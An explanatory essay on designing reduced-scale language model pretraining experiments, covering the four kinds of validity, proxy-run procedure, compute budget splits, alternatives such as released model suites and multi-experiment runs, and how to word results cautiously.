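Suppose a research group wants to know whether replacing a tenth of the web text with code would make a language model better at simple science questions. Its target model has 12 layers of width 768 and is trained for one pass over a corpus of 300 billion tokens. The group doesn't have enough compute for several such runs, so it trains a 6-layer version on a tenth of the corpus, three times with code and three times without. The models trained with code score 1.2 points higher on ARC Easy on average, and scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.4 points.

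### Four ways to be wrong

König and colleagues treat a study like this as a substitute for an ideal experiment, which would train the target model many times with and without the code and compute

effect = average score with code − average score without code

The effect is specific to one *training recipe*, meaning everything the researchers control, including the architecture, data and settings. A reduced study can miss this effect in four ways, which König and colleagues take from a social science classification.

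*Statistical validity* concerns whether the estimate is reliable or mostly luck. With three runs on each side, the 1.2-point difference has a standard error of about 0.33, so luck is an unlikely explanation. With one run on each side, the standard error would be 0.57, and the group would have no way to estimate it.

*Internal validity* is the degree to which a study shows that the code caused the difference. If the group trained the models on code a month after the others, using a newer version of its software, the software could be responsible. Small experiments are good for internal validity because the group can keep everything else the same.

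*External validity* means that the effect carries over to the recipe that matters. The 12-layer model might gain 3 points from the code, or nothing. König and colleagues formally require the effect to be equal in both recipes, but for someone who only has to decide whether to add code, it is enough that the effect has the same sign.

A study has *construct validity* if it changed and measured what the question is about. The group pretrained with code and measured accuracy, so its construct validity is strong. It would be weaker if the group had fine-tuned a finished model on code, or estimated the score from a small sample of the questions. König and colleagues cite evidence that such estimates fail for the best models.

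More small runs can improve statistical validity but not external validity. Training a hundred more 6-layer models would pin down the 1.2 points very precisely but would not show what happens at 12 layers. König and colleagues therefore insist that proxy runs alone can't show that a result holds at a larger scale. Someone has to train larger models, though not necessarily the same group. Earlier studies can show that a certain kind of result usually transfers, as they have for pretraining loss, and theory can sometimes explain why it should.

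### A procedure

1. Name the target. Write down its size, its data, the length of training, how its developers will tune it, and the outcome to predict. The later steps match the proxy to these, and "large language models" is too vague to match.

2. Decide whether to predict a number or choose an option. A forecast depends on the shape of a curve, so it needs several sizes. A choice only needs a reliable difference, and Magnusson and colleagues found that ranking data recipes at one size worked as well as comparing forecasts for the same compute.

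3. Match the token-to-parameter ratio, and cut each source so that it repeats as often as in the target run. Both affect how much a model gains from a given text. In the example, each run reads its text once, so the repetition matches, but the ratio doesn't.

4. Tune each option separately. Settings that happen to suit one option can produce a difference that disappears after tuning. To rank data recipes, a very low learning rate may be a cheaper substitute.

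5. Use a few well-separated sizes. Noise in the measured losses tilts the fitted line, and it tilts it less when the sizes are far apart. With two sizes that differ by a factor of 8, the same error changes the slope a third as much as with sizes that differ by a factor of 2.

6. Keep the largest size for a check. A curve with several free constants will pass close to almost any three or four points, so a good fit is weak evidence. A correct prediction for a model that the fit didn't include is the only direct evidence of transfer that a small study can produce.

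7. Measure the noise floor before interpreting any difference. Zhao and colleagues concluded from theirs that gains of less than about half a point on their benchmark average could be luck. Someone who compares many options also has to correct for the number of comparisons.

A reduced study can't always match the full-scale ratio of training tokens to parameters. With separate input and output embeddings, the 12-layer model has 162 million parameters and trains on about 1,850 tokens per parameter, while the 6-layer model has 120 million and trains on 250 per parameter. Matching the ratio would mean training the 6-layer model on 222 billion tokens, which saves little compute, or using a model with 16 million parameters, most of them in embeddings. As a precaution, researchers can instead repeat the comparison on 3 billion tokens, using a tenth of the compute, to see whether the effect of the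 code changes between 25 and 250 tokens per parameter. If it does, there's no reason to expect it to stop changing at 250.

Lourie and colleagues reduce the compute needed to study several training lengths. They train each model once with a constant learning rate and save a copy after every eighth of the run. They then train each copy for another 25% of the steps it has already taken, lowering the learning rate to almost zero. This gives eight complete schedules for 2.1 times the compute of the main run, compared with 5.6 times for eight separate runs.

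Researchers disagree about whether to tune each option separately. Zhao and colleagues avoid it because unequal effort could favour one method. If the target model's developers will use standard settings whatever the experiment finds, the proxies should use them too. Otherwise, researchers can tune each option with the same number of random tries from the same ranges. Lourie and colleagues drew learning rates between 0.00001 and 0.1 and weight decay between 0.0001 and 1, evenly on a logarithmic scale. They gave post-norm more tries than pre-norm, but post-norm still did worse, so the unequal effort can't explain the result.

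Some questions involve too many interacting choices for this procedure. *No Second Run* (2026) describes how SII and Xinxu AI trained a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters on 11.8 trillion tokens. The team argues that when a question involves the architecture, data, settings and software together, a proxy study that could settle it takes as much compute as the run it was meant to protect. So the team made two pilot runs, stopped them at 1 trillion and 3 trillion tokens, and used them to look for faults rather than to forecast scores. In the second pilot, two layers were distributing tokens very unevenly among their experts, although the average over all layers looked normal.

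After 1 trillion tokens, the average score on 22 benchmarks was 47.8 in the first pilot, 52.0 in the second and 56.8 in the main run. The team changed the data and the settings together, so these scores can't show which change helped. Changing both at once is reasonable if the aim is a good model, but it would be a serious flaw in a study of any one change.

### Dividing a budget

With data grown in proportion to model size, one run at 1 billion parameters costs as much as 16 runs at 268 million, 64 at 134 million, 1,024 at 34 million or 65,536 at 4 million. Suppose a group has the compute for one run at 1 billion and wants to know which of two options is better at that size. It could spend everything on one thing:

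| Everything goes to | Runs for each option | Can detect | Can't detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning | 512 combinations of settings at 34 million | A difference between two well-tuned small models | Whether the difference shrinks or reverses with size |
| Seeds | 32 seeds at 134 million | A difference of about 0.7 standard deviations | Whether the shared settings favour one option |
| Size | 1 run at about 700 million | A difference far above any plausible noise | Whether a smaller difference comes from luck or settings |

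("Detect" here means an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level.)

A mixed plan is less precise at each task but covers all of them:

| Runs for each option | Share of the budget, both options | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 128 at 4 million | 0.4% | Wide search for good settings |
| 128 at 34 million | 25% | Search again, and compare the tuned options |
| 8 at 134 million | 25% | Try five settings near the expected best, then run the winner with three new seeds |
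| 3 at 268 million | 37.5% | Held-out check, with all settings fixed in advance |
| None | 12% | Reserve for failed runs |

The new seeds at 134 million are necessary because the winner of five tries was probably a little lucky, so its first score would overstate how good it is.

Three seeds for each option at 268 million parameters can detect a difference of about three standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 0.21 points, as for Zhao and colleagues' benchmark average, the check can detect a difference of about 0.6 points. If it is 2 points, as Magnusson and colleagues found for some recipes on most benchmarks, the check can detect only differences of about 6 points or more, and the group should choose a less noisy measure before it trains anything. The plan also can't detect a reversal between 268 million and 1 billion parameters, a range over which compute still increases 16-fold.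 The group could replace the six runs at 268 million with one pair at 500 million, which would use half of the budget. That pair would be closer to the target size but would give no estimate of the noise at its own size.

Most of the tuning belongs at the small sizes, and not only because runs there are cheap. Near the best settings, the gap between the best result found and the best possible one shrinks roughly as

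gap ∝ M^(−2/γ)

where M is the number of random tries and γ is the effective number of hyperparameters, meaning those that still make a difference there. Lourie and colleagues found that γ falls as models grow, eventually to 1. If 100 tries are enough when γ is 2, then about 14 are enough when γ is 1, but 858 are necessary when γ is 3. The formula ignores noise between seeds, so these figures are best treated as a rough guide.

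A group that needs a forecast should move more of its compute to the largest size in the fit. Suppose it fits a straight line to the logarithm of the loss at four equally spaced sizes and forecasts one step further. By Lourie and colleagues' calculation, an error at the largest size shifts the forecast by its full amount. An error at the smallest or second-largest size shifts it by half as much, and one at the second-smallest has no effect. If a run at each size takes four times as much compute as one at the size below, the largest size should get about 0.8 times as many runs as the second-largest and 3.2 times as much compute. Lourie and colleagues haven't tried this plan, and it assumes that the irreducible loss is known, which it rarely is.

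Counting operations also understates how long very small models take to train. Training a 1-billion-parameter model on 20 tokens per parameter would take about 210 hours on one A100 at half its theoretical peak speed. Lourie and colleagues report only that a 4-million-parameter model trains in under an hour on one GPU. If it took 15 minutes, the 256 smallest runs in the mixed plan would use 0.4% of the operations but 64 hours of GPU time. Timing one run at each size before dividing the budget would reveal this difference.

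### What else could the group do?

The alternative that takes the least compute is to use models that others have already trained for comparison. *DataDecide* offers 1,050 models and more than 30,000 checkpoints. Pythia compares only two data recipes but includes larger models, and *PolyPythias* (2025) adds 45 runs to it, for a total of ten seeds at each of five sizes. A group working with similar models can use those seeds to estimate its noise floor. It can also train its own small models on the *DataDecide* recipes and check their ranking against the finished 1-billion-parameter models, which tests the ranking at a larger scale with almost no extra compute.

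A released suite's main weakness is that it contains only the comparisons its makers chose. Every full *DataDecide* run has about 100 tokens per parameter, and below 1 billion parameters the second and third seeds stop after a quarter of the target compute. An early checkpoint used to fill such a gap can understate what a complete run on less data achieves. *EvoLM* (2025) found this by comparing complete runs of 20 and 40 billion tokens with checkpoints from the same points in a 160-billion-token run. This matters most for predicting a number, since unfinished runs were good enough for ranking the *DataDecide* recipes.

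*Continued training* starts from an existing checkpoint and adds the text of interest. It lets a group work with a model of the target's size, but it changes the question being studied, because the model has already learned most of what it knows from other text. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) shows how much the starting point matters. A model with the TinyLlama architecture, trained from scratch on Portuguese, reached a combined benchmark score of 11.7. A model that started from TinyLlama itself, which was trained mainly on English, reached 27.1 with half as many Portuguese tokens. In the code example, continued training would show what code adds to a model that already handles English well, and possibly code too. That may be useful to know, but the effect could differ from that of including code from the start.

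Comparing public models takes very little compute and can include very large models. Its main weakness is internal validity, because the models differ in several ways at once. For example, models trained on more code may score higher partly because they are newer, and König and colleagues cite evidence that newer models are trained on text chosen to resemble benchmark tasks. Published scores are also a biased sample, because some companies test many variants privately and release only the best. Researchers could adjust for known differences between models, but many developers don't disclose their data mixture. Pooling many model families makes the estimate more precise, but it then describes an average family rather than the target.

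A group can also put several experiments into one training run. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, ran ten at once in a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 210 billion tokens, and repeated them at three other sizes up to 2.7 billion parameters. Together the experiments changed only 1.8% of the data. One experiment added benchmark questions and their answers to the training data, and the finished model scored about 1 point too high on questions that appeared four times and 19 points too high on those that appeared 144 times. Five of the experiments repeated earlier studies and reached the same broad conclusions. On benchmark questions that no experiment had touched, the model scored 55.2%, compared with 55.5% for a model trained without the experiments.

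The main weakness is interference, because all the experiments change the same parameters. Bordt and Pawelczyk test for it before the main run:

1. Take a checkpoint of a similar model and train it for a few more steps, with one experiment's data replacing about 1% of the text.
2. Measure the outcomes of all the experiments, not just that one.
3. Repeat this for each experiment, and once more with all of them together.

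To see whether the test works, the researchers tried it on benchmarks that probably overlap. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy raised accuracy on ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points. They found no significant interference among their own ten experiments, though the test wasn't suitable for one of them, which concerned word-for-word memorisation. The test also relies on continued training, so it could miss interference that builds up over a long run.

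This approach suits questions about small changes to the data, such as how many copies of a text a model needs before it memorises it. It can't compare two architectures, and a mixture with 10% code is too large a change to share a run with other experiments. Some single-run studies don't change the training at all. König and colleagues describe one on tokenisation, which compares word pieces that only just made it into the vocabulary with others that just missed. Since the cut-off is arbitrary, the two groups are nearly as comparable as randomly assigned ones.

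### How to word the result

The group with the 6-layer models could report its result in at least three ways:

| Wording | Status |
|---|---|
| "In 6-layer models of width 768 trained on 30 billion tokens, replacing 10% of the web text with code raised ARC Easy accuracy by 1.2 points (three seeds per mixture, standard deviation 0.4)." | Supported |
| "The same change would probably help the 12-layer model trained on the full corpus." | Plausible but untested |
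| "Training on code improves reasoning in language models." | Overstated |

The second sentence relies on other people's experiments. In *DataDecide*, results from small models correctly predicted the better of two recipes about 80% of the time across a fiftyfold difference in compute, and the difference here is less than fourteenfold. But those small models had the same token-to-parameter ratio as their targets, unlike the models here. To keep the word "probably", the group should give this reasoning next to it.

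The group could also train one pair of 12-layer models on 30 billion tokens, which would take a fifth of the compute of a single full run and show whether the effect holds with the extra layers. Training a pair of 6-layer models on the whole corpus would test the effect of more data, but it would take about one and a half times the compute of a full run. Even if code helped in both pairs, the group wouldn't have tested more layers and more data together.

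The third sentence calls one benchmark of school science questions "reasoning" and one mixture "code", and it omits the size of the models. Titles and abstracts, where claims like this often start, have little room for detail, but "in 6-layer models" adds only three words.

Zhao and colleagues word their conclusions more carefully. They ran most methods only once at 3 billion parameters, so at that size they report whether each method helped or hurt and whether its training broke down. They draw no conclusions from the order of the methods that helped. They also limit their main finding to models of 1.2 to 3 billion parameters, one set of benchmarks and one shared training recipe.

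A negative result needs the same care. If the two mixtures had scored equally, the group could have ruled out only an effect of more than about 0.9 points in either direction for its 6-layer models. "Code doesn't help" would be an overstatement even for those models, and the study could not have detected an effect that appears only in deeper ones.
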